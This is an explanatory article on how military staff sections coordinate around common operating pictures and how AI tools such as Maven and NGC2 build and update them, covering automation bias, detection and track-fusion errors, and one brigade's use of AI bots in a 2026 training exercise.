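# AI-maintained common operating pictures in military headquarters: staff coordination and automation bias

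## What is a common operating picture, and how do staff sections coordinate around it?

A common operating picture is a shared display of a military operation, usually a digital map, that a commander and staff use to follow events and make plans. It shows where their own forces are, where they believe the enemy is, which unit is responsible for each area, and how much fuel, ammunition and working equipment each unit has. Staffs once built it by hand, using paper maps with transparent overlays, and they still do so when the network fails. AI software now helps compile it.

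### A display built on common data

In 2003, Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* quoted the US Defense Department's definition of a common operating picture as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". The article also reported a move towards user-defined pictures, on the argument that people who look at different things can combine their different views. That argument has largely been accepted. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command and control, uses the spelling "common operational picture" and describes a display "tailored to the user's requirements and based on common data and information". A single display remains the ideal, but several are acceptable, written reports can form part of the picture, and each level of command builds its own version. A logistics officer and an air defence officer may therefore look at rather different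 maps based on the same data. The older wording survives in Sõnaveeb's *COP*, an entry in an Estonian military term bank, which gives both definitions.

The symbols on the map look alike, but some show measurements, some show judgements and some show orders. Defense Update's *Common Operation Picture (COP)* describes a system in which each friendly unit reports its own GPS coordinates, while brigade intelligence officers prepare the enemy symbols and merge them with information from higher headquarters. Friendly positions are therefore mostly measurements, and enemy positions are mostly somebody's judgement. Boundaries and other control measures are orders. A boundary marks the area within which one commander is free to operate, and other control measures regulate artillery fire, airspace or minefields. Moving a boundary changes what units may do, whereas moving an enemy symbol changes only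 the headquarters' estimate of where the enemy is.

Supply and status figures mean little until the staff section presenting them adds what it will do about them. The Company Leader's *Operationalizing the Battle Staff in Garrison* (2019), from an officers' professional blog, gives the example of a company that reports 5 out of 15 for a type of communications equipment. The signal section shows this figure on its part of the picture and adds that it will put that company's armoured vehicles first in the following week's maintenance.

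The U.S. Army expects the common operating picture to be wrong in places because of late reports, mistaken reports, enemy deception and other causes. It expects commanders to understand the situation by applying their own judgement to the display.

### Staff sections and their cycle of work

A headquarters divides its work among staff sections, each responsible for one function. The US Army numbers these sections. In a present-day division, G1 is personnel, G2 intelligence, G3 operations, G4 logistics, G5 plans and G6 communications. G1 and G2 had the same functions in *FM 101-5*, an older Army staff manual. Battalions and brigades use an S in place of the G. A separate fires cell handles artillery and other long-range weapons. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a guide to division planning, reports that some divisions have an authorised staff of more than 580 people. Nine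 of them belong to the plans cell and five to the future operations cell, which together have to combine the sections' work into plans for the coming fights.

Every section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the section's function can support what comes next. Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, say it should include facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units down to two levels below, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with the risk attached to each. They complain that staffs brief the raw data and leave the conclusions until the end or omit them. They compare the estimate to the sum 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, where the commander needs the nine and the section should be ready to show the two, the four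 and the three to anyone who wants to check.

The sections meet according to the battle rhythm, the headquarters' schedule of meetings, reports and briefings. Harrell describes a division's daily cycle as roughly following the steps of planning. The staff re-examine the situation in an update brief. A plans working group develops courses of action, or candidate plans for the mission, and a further briefing puts them to the commander for approval. A daily order sends out the result, and an assessment meeting compares progress with the plan. The plan is a synchronisation matrix, a table of what each unit and function does in each phase. The plans cell works it out day by day, and the future operations cell then refines it into an execution matrix, in blocks of two or four hours, for the people who run the fight.

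### One bridge, four estimates

A hypothetical division plans to send its 1st Brigade across a river by road bridge on Wednesday morning. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, a patrol radios that the bridge is down. The night watch logs the message and puts a symbol on the map. This headquarters has no AI, so people do all the reading, asking and calculating that follows.

The intelligence section first questions the report, because the patrol was looking in the dark and may have confused the road bridge with a railway bridge half a kilometre upstream. It requests a drone flight at first light and treats the loss of the road bridge as an assumption until then. It also has to reconsider the enemy's intentions, since the demolition presumably had a purpose.

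Operations looks for another way across. Engineers could float a bridge at a site 12 kilometres to the south, but the division has only one set of bridging equipment, and the plan assigned it to the 2nd Brigade. Logistics had counted on fuel trucks following the 1st Brigade over the road bridge. The southern route adds 40 kilometres each way, or two hours at convoy speed, so logistics now wants the brigade to set off with a second day's fuel. The fires cell finds that the southern site is out of range of its guns, which will have to move on Tuesday night.

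Each of these revisions is sensible on its own, but they conflict because the bridging equipment, the guns and the fuel all need the same road south on the same night. No single estimate shows this conflict. For this reason, Harrell, Villanueva and colleagues (2024), in *Staff Processes in Large-scale Combat Operations Part 1*, ask for an "integrated" running estimate that shows how each function's plans affect the others.

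The clash may go unnoticed for hours. Harrell and colleagues open with a similar scenario, in which a division crossing a river has lost half its bridging and the commander wants options now. The next planning meeting is three hours away, and the next written order is fourteen hours away. They also report that in the Army's large command-post exercises, most of the staff works by day, the running estimates go stale overnight, and units then spend several hours of the morning catching up. Some of the delay is clerical. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe planners who reconcile and reformat spreadsheets by hand, which leads to mistakes and stale figures.

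Staff sections can also disagree because they update their estimates at different times. If logistics last updated its estimate at ten in the evening and fires updated at three in the morning, one may be planning for a river with a bridge and the other for the same river without one. Even when their data match, the sections judge plans by different criteria. A route may be acceptable to operations because the brigade arrives in time, but unacceptable to logistics because the trucks cannot get back.

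By the nine o'clock meeting the drone has confirmed the damage. The sections brief in turn, and the clash comes out when the fires officer and the logistics officer name the same road. The deputy commander takes the bridging away from the 2nd Brigade, gives it first use of the road, puts the guns second and the fuel last, and moves the crossing to Thursday. Operations rewrites the matrix:

| Function | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
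|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Confirm the damage; start watching the southern site | Report enemy movement towards the site | Watch for a counterattack |
| 1st Brigade | Hold | Move south (previously: cross by the road bridge) | Cross by the floating bridge |
| Engineers | Take the bridging south, first on the road | Build the bridge after dark | Keep it open |
| Fires | Move the guns, second on the road | Take up positions (previously: cover the road bridge) | Cover the crossing |
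| Logistics | Load a second day's fuel | Bring the fuel south, last on the road | Follow the brigade across |

The headquarters then sends the brigades a fragmentary order, which changes only the parts of the existing order affected by the loss of the bridge.

### What the meeting adds

Staff could have sent nearly all the data in that meeting by message, and a shared table of road bookings might have exposed the clash sooner. But somebody also had to decide to take equipment from one brigade and give it to another, and it helped that the people who lost out could object and hear the reason.

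The U.S. Army's manual holds that communication between staffs builds trust and cohesion regardless of the quality of the information exchanged, and that common databases speed up information sharing but "cannot replace the personal contact that adds perspective". Harrell makes a narrower claim that would be easier to test. When the plans cell briefs its plan to the future operations cell face to face, the receiving team asks questions and finds weaknesses that the planners no longer see after days on the same problem. In the exercises he draws on, the handover is often just a set of files in a shared folder. These claims rest on the beliefs and observations of experienced doctrine writers and exercise observers, who give no measurement of how much a meeting improves a plan.

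The manual does describe a case from 17 January 1991, when the commander of the US VII Corps, in Saudi Arabia, received a radio report that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border. Two of his subordinates were listening on the same net. Within seconds the aviation commander said he had alerted two attack helicopter battalions, and the commander of the nearest ground unit said he had ordered a unit forward to find the enemy. Neither had waited for an instruction. The U.S. Army credits training, teamwork and trust, which is plausible because the radio report contained nothing about who should do what.

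Some in the same army criticise scheduled meetings. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *2024 MCTP Key Observations*, which summarises a year of observed command-post exercises, finds that units tend to fight from meetings when they should be fighting from the operations floor. Its example is close to the bridge case. At two in the morning, a division is crossing a river with two brigades. One has run into an obstacle too deep to breach and has lost more than a battalion's worth of strength. The other has met only a minor obstacle, but enemy armour could counterattack within two hours, and the division commander is off the network. The deputy commander connects the brigades with the staff, asks for options, and makes the second brigade the main effort by a spoken order. No meeting was scheduled, but the people concerned still talked to one another before he decided. The critics object to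 holding such conversations on a timetable, and a headquarters can have them without one.

### Seeing the same symbol, drawing different conclusions

Officers at the bridge meeting also argued about what the demolition meant. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided situational awareness into three levels, which help show where they disagreed. The first is perception, where an officer notices the symbol and knows that the bridge is down. The second is comprehension, where the officer understands what that means for the task, in this case that the 1st Brigade cannot cross on Wednesday as planned. The third is projection, where the officer anticipates what comes next, for instance that the enemy will have an extra day to reinforce the far bank before the brigade crosses. Each level depends on the one before it, so an officer who has not noticed the symbol cannot work out its consequences.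 Many officers do notice a symbol but don't work out what it means for the task.

Suppose the intelligence officer and the operations officer look at the destroyed bridge. The intelligence officer reasons that the enemy needed the bridge for a counterattack, so destroying it means they have given up on the counterattack and are pulling back. She wants to cross quickly, before the enemy gets away, even without the guns. The operations officer reasons that the enemy means to stay and destroyed the bridge to force the division towards sites that enemy artillery already covers. He wants to wait for the guns. Both officers have perceived everything on the display, made sense of it and projected it forward, but they would send the brigade across the river on different days.

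Shared situational awareness is the awareness the two officers have in common, which is little more than the fact that the bridge is gone. Shared understanding would be agreement on what that fact means and what to do about it. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, warns against expecting dashboards to produce shared understanding. He argues that teams can observe the same data and reach incompatible conclusions because they work from different assumptions, authorities and incentives. (He uses "situational awareness" to mean knowing what is happening, which is narrower than Endsley's sense.) Farnell doesn't test this claim, but the bridge case shows how easily it can be true.

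The two officers' initial disagreement was useful, because if both had read the demolition as a retreat, nobody would have raised the possibility of a trap. This is the old argument for user-defined pictures, that different views are worth having as long as people bring them together before the decision. At nine in the morning, a headquarters is probably better off with two answers, though it needs a common one by the time the order goes out.

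### Relying on the machine too much or too little

In the process described so far, a person makes every entry on the map. AI software can instead find the damage in an image and place the destroyed-bridge symbol itself. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses chiefly for targeting, already does machine-assisted object detection of this general kind, as Matei and Reed describe. Software that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a person is a decision-support system. The person must judge how much to rely on it.

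Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its reliability warrants. Matei and Reed describe it as people's tendency to overtrust AI, especially AI that has proved reliable. The term covers two kinds of mistake, but their description clearly conveys only one.

An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. Suppose the software mistakes a wrecked railway bridge for the road bridge and marks the road bridge as destroyed. A logistics officer then sends the fuel convoy on the long route south without checking the patrol log on the next desk, which records trucks driving over the road bridge an hour earlier.

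An error of omission is missing something because the system did not report it. This time the road bridge really is down, but the latest image is a day old and the software raises no alert. The patrol's message is in the log, but the operations officer has got used to alerts for anything important, does not read it, and lets the brigade drive to the river. Omission is the harder error for the map's users to notice because the map looks the same as it did yesterday and has no wrong symbol to check.

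Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: staff reject an automated output they should have accepted. A section that saw the software misplace a bridge last week may dismiss a correct alert this week, wait six hours for a patrol to confirm it, and lose the time it needed to move the guns.

A bad outcome does not by itself prove either fault. An officer who follows a dependable system, with no evidence to the contrary, will sometimes be wrong, and that is bad luck. The standard is calibrated reliance: following a system as often as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. Some invented numbers show what this asks of a person. Say that when the software marks a bridge as destroyed it is right 95 times in 100 on clear daylight images and 60 times in 100 on hazy ones. A needless detour costs the convoy six hours, and a drone check costs half an hour. On a clear image, accepting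 the symbol unchecked costs 0.05 × 6 hours on average, or 18 minutes, which is less than the check. On a hazy image it costs 0.4 × 6 hours, or 2 hours 24 minutes, and the check is cheap by comparison. (The sum assumes that the drone always settles the question and that lost time is the only cost. If the detour also runs past enemy guns, checking pays much sooner.)

So the same officer, using the same software, ought to accept one symbol and question the other. To do that, he has to know what kind of image each symbol is based on, but a plain bridge symbol looks the same in both cases.

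## How does AI build and update the picture?

Software may process information about a bridge in six stages before its symbol appears on the map. It takes in images and messages, picks out objects, matches reports about the same object, labels the object friendly or hostile, and links it to units, places and tasks. It then selects what each staff section will see.

Most of this work is data fusion, which means combining reports from several sources into one estimate. Air defence centres were already doing this with computers in the 1950s, when they turned radar echoes into tracks. A track is the system's record of one object over time, with its identity, position and time of last report. Neural networks that recognise vehicles in images arrived much later, followed by language models that answer questions and write summaries. Errors in fusion are easier to measure than errors in written summaries.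 Engineers can drive a hundred trucks across a test range and count how many the fusion software misplaces, but to find the errors in a thousand summaries, someone has to check every sentence against the records behind it.

### Taking in feeds and reports

Suppose the division from the bridge example is searching the far bank of the river for enemy rocket launchers. Drones send video, satellites send images, listening posts send the estimated positions of radio transmitters, and scouts send short messages. The software converts these into records with the same fields: what the source observed, where, when, how precisely, and who or what reported it.

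The time field is easy to get wrong. Suppose a scout sees a launcher at the edge of a wood at 2.00, a drone photographs the same launcher in a quarry at 2.20, and a radio operator types in the scout's report at 2.40. If the software sorts reports by time of entry, it moves the launcher back to the wood. The map then shows an old position as the current one, although both reports were correct.

Free text also needs interpreting before it fits into fields. A language model can do that, but the US Marine Corps has avoided much of the work by changing how units report. Terrill (2026), in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, describes the Operational Data Integration Nexus, or ODIN, which the Corps made compulsory for all its units from 7 July 2026. Marines enter structured data instead of writing narrative situation reports, and AI tools combine the entries on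 a dashboard for commanders. A form is harder to misread, but it records only what it has fields for. The patrol that reported the bridge down had been looking in the dark, and the headquarters would not learn of that reason for doubt from a form that had a field for the bridge's condition but none for visibility.

The map will not show anything the software does not take in. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, reported that Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's task force for the Maven Smart System, told a conference in Brussels that AI pointed at only one system does not give a whole picture. Connecting many systems takes a lot of work. Pfaff and Hickey (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture*, a US Army War College study, stress that the data must be clean and structured, and that it is difficult to collect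 across different formats and security classifications. Units at the front also have less computing power. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, quotes an Army data and AI manager who says storage and computing are almost unlimited at the strategic level but "an entirely different story" at the foxhole.

### Finding 100 launchers among 10,000 objects

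A detector is a neural network trained on labelled images. It scores how closely each object in a new image resembles a launcher and flags any that score above a threshold people choose.

Take an area with 10,000 objects that might be launchers, including trucks, tractors, sheds and wrecks. Only 100 of them are. The detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, so it flags 90 launchers and 198 other things. Of the 288 flags on the map, 90 are right, or 31%. Yet the detector has classified 9,792 of the 10,000 objects correctly, and its vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98%. (A detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.)

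The detector raises so many false flags because launchers are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same detector would find 9 and wrongly flag about 200 other objects. Only about 4% of its flags would be right. A headquarters can therefore learn little from tests on a range full of targets about how far to trust a flag in an area with few.

Raising the threshold removes false flags, but it removes some launchers too. In this invented comparison, the higher setting finds 70% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest:

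| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| False flags | 198 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 78% |
| Time to review them, at one minute each | 4 h 48 min | 1 h 30 min |

The analysts save more than three hours, but twenty more launchers go unseen. The better setting depends on who is using the map. An intelligence officer who wants to know how many rockets could hit the river crossing can tolerate false flags if somebody reviews them. A fires officer with a handful of missiles would rather have fewer, more trustworthy flags. A single layer of identical launcher symbols doesn't suit either officer well. Keeping each object's score on the display could meet both needs.

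Checking the flagged objects with a second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. If the second sensor had the original error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, it would confirm 81 launchers and about 4 other objects among the 288 flagged. About 95% of the confirmed flags would be right. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a decoy that fools one camera will probably fool another.

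Heininger reports that the US Army's 4th Infantry Division already uses models it has trained to review sensor data and nominate targets. The commander then decides whether to order fire. She gives no rates of misses or false alarms for the models.

### One launcher or two?

Before the software can combine two reports, it has to determine whether they concern the same object. Suppose a drone locates a launcher with an error of about 50 metres. A minute later, a listening post picks up a radio transmitter 300 metres away, with an error of about 200 metres. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(50² + 200²), or about 206 metres. The gap between the reports is about one and a half times that. A common rule allows a gap of up to three times the combined error, so the software merges the reports into one track. If the second report had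 come from another drone, also with an error of 50 metres, the combined error would be about 71 metres. The gap would be more than four times that, so the software would start a second track.

This leaves out movement. A launcher driving at 20 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in fifteen minutes, so a report that old could match any launcher within five kilometres of the reported position. Tracking programs narrow the choice by predicting each object's path from its earlier speed and direction, and by comparing type and appearance. The prediction is of little use when a vehicle stops under trees for an hour and leaves by a different road.

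The AI can mistakenly merge reports of two launchers into one track, or split reports of one launcher into two tracks. The headquarters then underestimates or overestimates the enemy's firepower, and the symbols look normal in either case. The AI can also swap tracks when two vehicles pass close together, and so attach a launcher's history to a civilian lorry.

### Friend, enemy or unknown

The software assigns an identity based partly on an object's appearance, location and transmissions. Friendly vehicles send their own GPS positions, so a vehicle that sends nothing is more likely to be hostile. The probability also depends on the mix of friendly and enemy vehicles in the area. If one friendly tracker in five is silent at any moment, a silent truck has a 2% chance of being friendly where enemy trucks outnumber friendly ones nine to one, but a 17% chance near the front line, where the numbers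 are equal. A rule that labels every silent truck hostile would therefore be far more dangerous near the front line.

Connections do fail in practice, although the one-in-five figure is invented. In July 2026 the US Army tested its new command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), with about 10,000 participants in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Ready, but not done* (2026) reports that troops valued the system's real-time location tracking, but that equipment overheated and lost its connection fairly often. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. If a display keeps the last reported position of a vehicle that has dropped off the network, a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour will be five kilometres from its symbol after ten minutes.

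### Linking objects to the operation

Planners need to know where a launcher is, which enemy battalion it belongs to, which crossing sites it can reach and which friendly battery has the task of destroying it. Software can link these facts only if every program describes units, places and tasks in the same way. The agreed scheme is a common data model, which Maven users call an ontology.

At the bridge meeting, the staff discovered by talking that the bridging equipment, the guns and the fuel all needed the same road on Tuesday night. With linked records, software could have listed every task that used the road and shown the clash immediately, if each section had entered its new plan. Linking can also cause mistakes that are easy to miss. Two brigades may each have a 2nd Battalion, and the software may attach a report about one to the other. One database may record fuel in litres and another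 in gallons. A company that moves between brigades may count towards the strength of both for a day.

The US Army wants NGC2 to avoid such mismatches by giving all its applications one common source of data. In the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), officials announced that Anduril, a defence company, would lead this part of the system. Anduril will combine its Lattice software with Foundry, from Palantir, the company behind Maven. A third firm, Raft, will supply tools for registering and translating data. This arrangement doesn't ensure that the incoming data is correct.

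### What each section sees

Once the records are linked, each section can select its own layers. Twelve soldiers in Puerto Rico learned to do this in June 2026, when an Army Reserve support group moved to Maven, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. They practised laying data over maps in the Gaia application and building dashboards with little or no programming. The group is also due to get separate classified and unclassified operating pictures.

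Instructors copied the dashboards of the unit the group was about to replace. The Army says this put the group months ahead of schedule. Copied dashboards carry over the earlier users' good work and their blind spots. If the old unit had hidden all reports from a district it did not cover, the new unit would start out without seeing them too.

Gaps are hard to notice on any display. Some soldiers at the desert test told DefenseScoop that applications did not show the full range of data they needed. If the map shows no launcher in a wood, there may be none there, nobody may have looked, the detector may have missed one, or a filter may be hiding one.

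### Questions, summaries and agents

A language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, given a question and the material supplied with it. If an officer asks whether the 1st Brigade can cross the river on Thursday, the software searches the database for relevant records and passes them to the model, which writes the answer.

Suppose the records show that the bridging equipment left for the southern site on Tuesday evening, but contain no report of its arrival. The model writes, "The bridging equipment has reached the southern site and the brigade can cross on Thursday." The model invented the arrival, which is plausible because equipment that sets off usually arrives, and nothing in the wording shows that it was invented. The tracking program could attach an error of 200 metres to a transmitter's position, but readers have no similar way to judge a sentence in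 a summary unless the designers add an error estimate or link the sentence to its source.

Summaries can also mislead in more ordinary ways. A model may shorten "possibly destroyed" to "destroyed". The search may miss a record, leaving a summary that matches the material supplied but is wrong about the river.

AI processes too much text for people to check it all. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports officials' claim that Maven processes about six million pages a day for intelligence and operations. If the software made a serious mistake on one page in 10,000, it would get 600 pages wrong every day. Officials have not given an error rate, and the actual rate may be much higher or lower.

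A software agent is a language model with access to other programs and permission to take several steps by itself. It might read a report about the bridge, change the symbol, recalculate the convoy times, alter the synchronisation matrix and draft a new order. Its typical mistake is to take a sensible step on the wrong basis. The intelligence section treated the loss of the bridge as an assumption until a drone could fly at first light. An agent that took the night watch's symbol as fact would have rewritten the plan hours before anybody checked the bridge.

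Officials say more about preparing for such automation than about finished products. According to DVIDS, the US Army is developing a ten-day course in which selected soldiers will learn to automate data flows in Maven and build applications with AI tools. NATO has automated parts of its exercises. In the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the centre's commander says that the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 tested Maven on scripting the exercise and on the responses of the opposing forces. Because a mistake there spoils a training event, such a test is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with a live operating picture.

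### Maven's spread

The Maven Smart System covers most of this chain. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon established in 2017. According to AFCEA, Google was the first contractor but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the Army awarded a five-year, $480 million contract in 2024. Palantir now integrates the software. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the results.

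Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, claims that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). His count is loose, and he has an interest in the programme. The move in Puerto Rico is better documented. The reserve group gave up the Command Post Computing Environment, which needs its own servers and, according to the Army, displays static friendly and enemy positions. Maven needs only a user licence, and its algorithms detect and track targets in live feeds. The Army claims that the change cuts decision times from hours to seconds, but its article gives no measurements, and the unit had only just begun to train.

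Terrill reports that in March 2026 the Army began adding Maven to its command training, including the core course for mid-ranking officers at its staff college. The Marine Corps gave dozens of units access in August 2025, but only on the Pentagon's secret network. A licence that took effect on 1 October 2026 opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any authorised network. The Corps counted about 5,500 users in the month before an August training summit. That is few for a service with roughly 170,000 active members, although many Marines would have no reason to use a headquarters program.

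NATO bought its own version of Maven in the spring of 2025. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, would start using it within 30 days. Staff used it later that year in the exercise Steadfast Duel, according to the Joint Warfare Centre. NRDC-ITA (2026), a NATO corps headquarters in Italy, reported completing a course on it in January 2026. By March, it was running at NATO's supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint headquarters in the Netherlands. The deputy commander of a third headquarters, which was still waiting for it, told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

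News reports disagree about whether the system reached full operational capability. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that it did on 22 June 2026, while Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* mentions only initial capability. NATO's wording, carried by the Joint Warfare Centre, is "full technical operational capability" on 22 June. The alliance's communications agency, which helped to deliver the system, judged that it met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and a separate security board cleared it for NATO's classified network. The word "technical" matters because the software was ready and authorised for real missions, but NATO still had to extend it to subordinate headquarters. Forces News reports that by the end of November it was available to everyone in Allied Command Operations, and that Colonel David was complaining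 of middle-ranking colleagues who preferred to stick with PowerPoint.

The boldest claims about NATO's system come from the press and the vendor. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian report based on an article in The Times, says 20 operators do analysis that once took about 2,000 specialists. It doesn't describe a test in which both groups did the same work to the same standard, so the comparison doesn't show whether the 20 operators make more mistakes.

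### NGC2 and Delta

NGC2 is broader than Maven because it includes radios and computers as well as software. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, divides it into four layers. The transport layer moves information between users, the infrastructure layer stores and processes it, the data layer gives programs a common source, and the application layer contains the tools that soldiers see. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, nearly $3 billion of it for transport and infrastructure.

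The 4th Infantry Division has tried Anduril's prototype, and the 25th has tried a rival from Lockheed Martin. After the desert test, officials said the system was ready for more units, while the 4th Division's commander called it "functional but not optimized" (Military Times, 2026). In August, GAO still listed the common operating picture itself as in development. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found no schedule for equipping units beyond 2027 and no estimate of the total cost.

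Higher headquarters will probably get the new software first. The Army official in charge of the programme told DefenseScoop that it is easier to provide data and applications there than radios and computers at the front. A corps could therefore have a modern display before all its brigades have the equipment to keep it up to date.

Volunteers from Aerorozvidka, a group of drone builders and programmers, started Ukraine's Delta, and the defence ministry later adopted it. Delta collects sightings from drones, satellites, other sensors and people on the ground on a shared digital map. *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, a Bulgarian article about NATO's Maven, describes the two systems as similar in concept but different in scale. A map that depends on human sightings can have several of the same errors as one that depends on detectors. Two observers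 in different villages may report the same tank, and it may stay on the map after it has driven away.

### What official testers have found

The most critical official document to become public is an internal security memo from September 2025, in which Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, rated the prototype "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", Chiulli wrote, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open all applications and data regardless of clearance or need, and no log recorded what they did. One outside application had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had over 200 weaknesses that still needed assessment.

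Missing logs are a problem for an operating picture even without a spy in the system. If a bridge symbol changes overnight and the staff cannot tell who opened or altered the record, they cannot easily trace the mistake.

Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and the concerns had already been dealt with. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, and Chiulli's superior described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing weaknesses. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), an Army official said that by August 2026 every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. These descriptions come from the people responsible for the procedures. They make it likely that the Army has fixed some of the faults, but they are not a new assessment.

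The Army's test command has been more favourable. It evaluated NGC2 at an exercise in January and February 2026. According to GAO's summary of its report, the command found progress in AI applications and in sharing data with partners. It also found the communications links resilient, although the exercise did not stress them to full capacity. The testers listed poor connections, the translation of data between parts of the system, and the system's vulnerabilities as subjects for later events. GAO's summary has no figures for false detections, wrongly merged tracks or errors in summaries.

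The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's central office for operational testing, has an entry for the Command Post Computing Environment, the older system that the reserve group in Puerto Rico gave up. It has no separate entry for Maven or NGC2 among the Army and department-wide programmes.

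## What changes in the work of staff sections when AI does the updating?

The most detailed account of AI in everyday staff work comes from the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division, an infantry brigade that went to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Visiting brigades there fight a resident opposing force called Geronimo. *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) is the transcript of a briefing in which the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described the exercise to reporters. Three captains from his staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, wrote a separate account for the Modern War Institute. All four were reporting on their own work, and no brigade without AI fought the same battle for comparison. Their accounts are useful mainly for their detail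 about what the software did and what it got wrong.

### A bot for every section

Bell's personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections each built a bot by supplying a language model with doctrine and the brigade's own procedures and document formats. The intelligence bot had the most material to process. In ten days the brigade's drones generated more than 25,000 spot reports, which are short messages about what an observer or sensor has seen, or about one every 35 seconds. If analysts spent two minutes on each, reading them all would take seven people working twelve-hour shifts every day.

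A brigade could hardly spare seven people for this, so without the bot the analysts would probably have skimmed the reports or ignored many of them. It is fairer to compare the bot with analysts working that way than with seven careful readers. Bell says the bot helped his staff make sense of the battlefield and respond faster than Geronimo. He doesn't say how many reports it misread or left out.

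Software of this kind could help most at night, when running estimates go out of date. In the bridge example, a bot could have added the 40-kilometre detour to the convoy times within seconds of the patrol's 2 a.m. message, so that logistics and fires were planning from the same information about the crossing. But it would have made the same change just as quickly if the patrol had confused the road bridge with the railway bridge, and few officers are awake at that hour to check which bridge the patrol meant.

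### From the division's order to the brigade's

When a division sends down a new order, the brigade's staff officers first search it for stated and implied tasks, limits on what the brigade may do, command relationships and deadlines. At Fort Polk, an AI tool extracted these items, and officers checked and interpreted them. The brigade could then send its battalions a warning order, which gives them early notice of the mission so they can start preparing.

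The accounts differ on how long this took. The captains say the brigade published a complete warning order within one hour of receiving the division's order, while Bell says it took under half an hour. Both can be true if the captains gave an upper limit or Bell meant a shorter first version. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* and DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) repeat Bell's figure, but they took it from his briefing, so they are not independent evidence for it.

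The staff then began mission analysis, working out what the order required of them. A second tool turned the documents into a structured draft, so the operations officer went into the briefing with a draft to correct instead of a folder of marked-up notes. The staff still decided which tasks were essential, which assumptions were safe and which risks mattered.

The captains were most impressed by how the brigade wrote its orders. About twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool recorded the discussion, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had produced a first draft of the brigade's order in the Army's format. AI also drafted the order's timelines and synchronisation tools. The staff normally has to correct all of these by hand whenever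 a plan changes.

Before the synchronisation meeting, the brigade's executive officer used an AI tool to generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. He took the questions into the meeting, where people answered them.

| Step | By hand | With AI | What people still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the higher order | Officers search it for tasks, limits and deadlines | A tool extracts a list | Whether the list is complete and correct |
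| Updating estimates | Sections read reports and revise their figures | A bot sorts and summarises the reports | Whether a report is true, and what it means for the plan |
| Drafting the order | Somebody writes it up from notes of what the planners said | A tool drafts it from a transcript | Every unit, name, place and time |
| Keeping the matrix consistent | Staff correct each table after every change | A tool redrafts the tables | Whether they all reflect the latest decision |
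| Preparing meetings | Officers assemble material and think of questions | A tool drafts material and questions | Whether the questions matter for this plan |

The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in roughly 23 hours. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters should spend no more than a third of the available time on its own planning and leave the rest to its subordinates. If 23 hours was exactly a third, the battalions had 46. Bell says that at Fort Polk a brigade's order for a defence normally comes out about when Geronimo sends its scouts forward. His came out 72 hours earlier. The battalions used the time to rehearse, build every planned obstacle and then add more, and the defence held.

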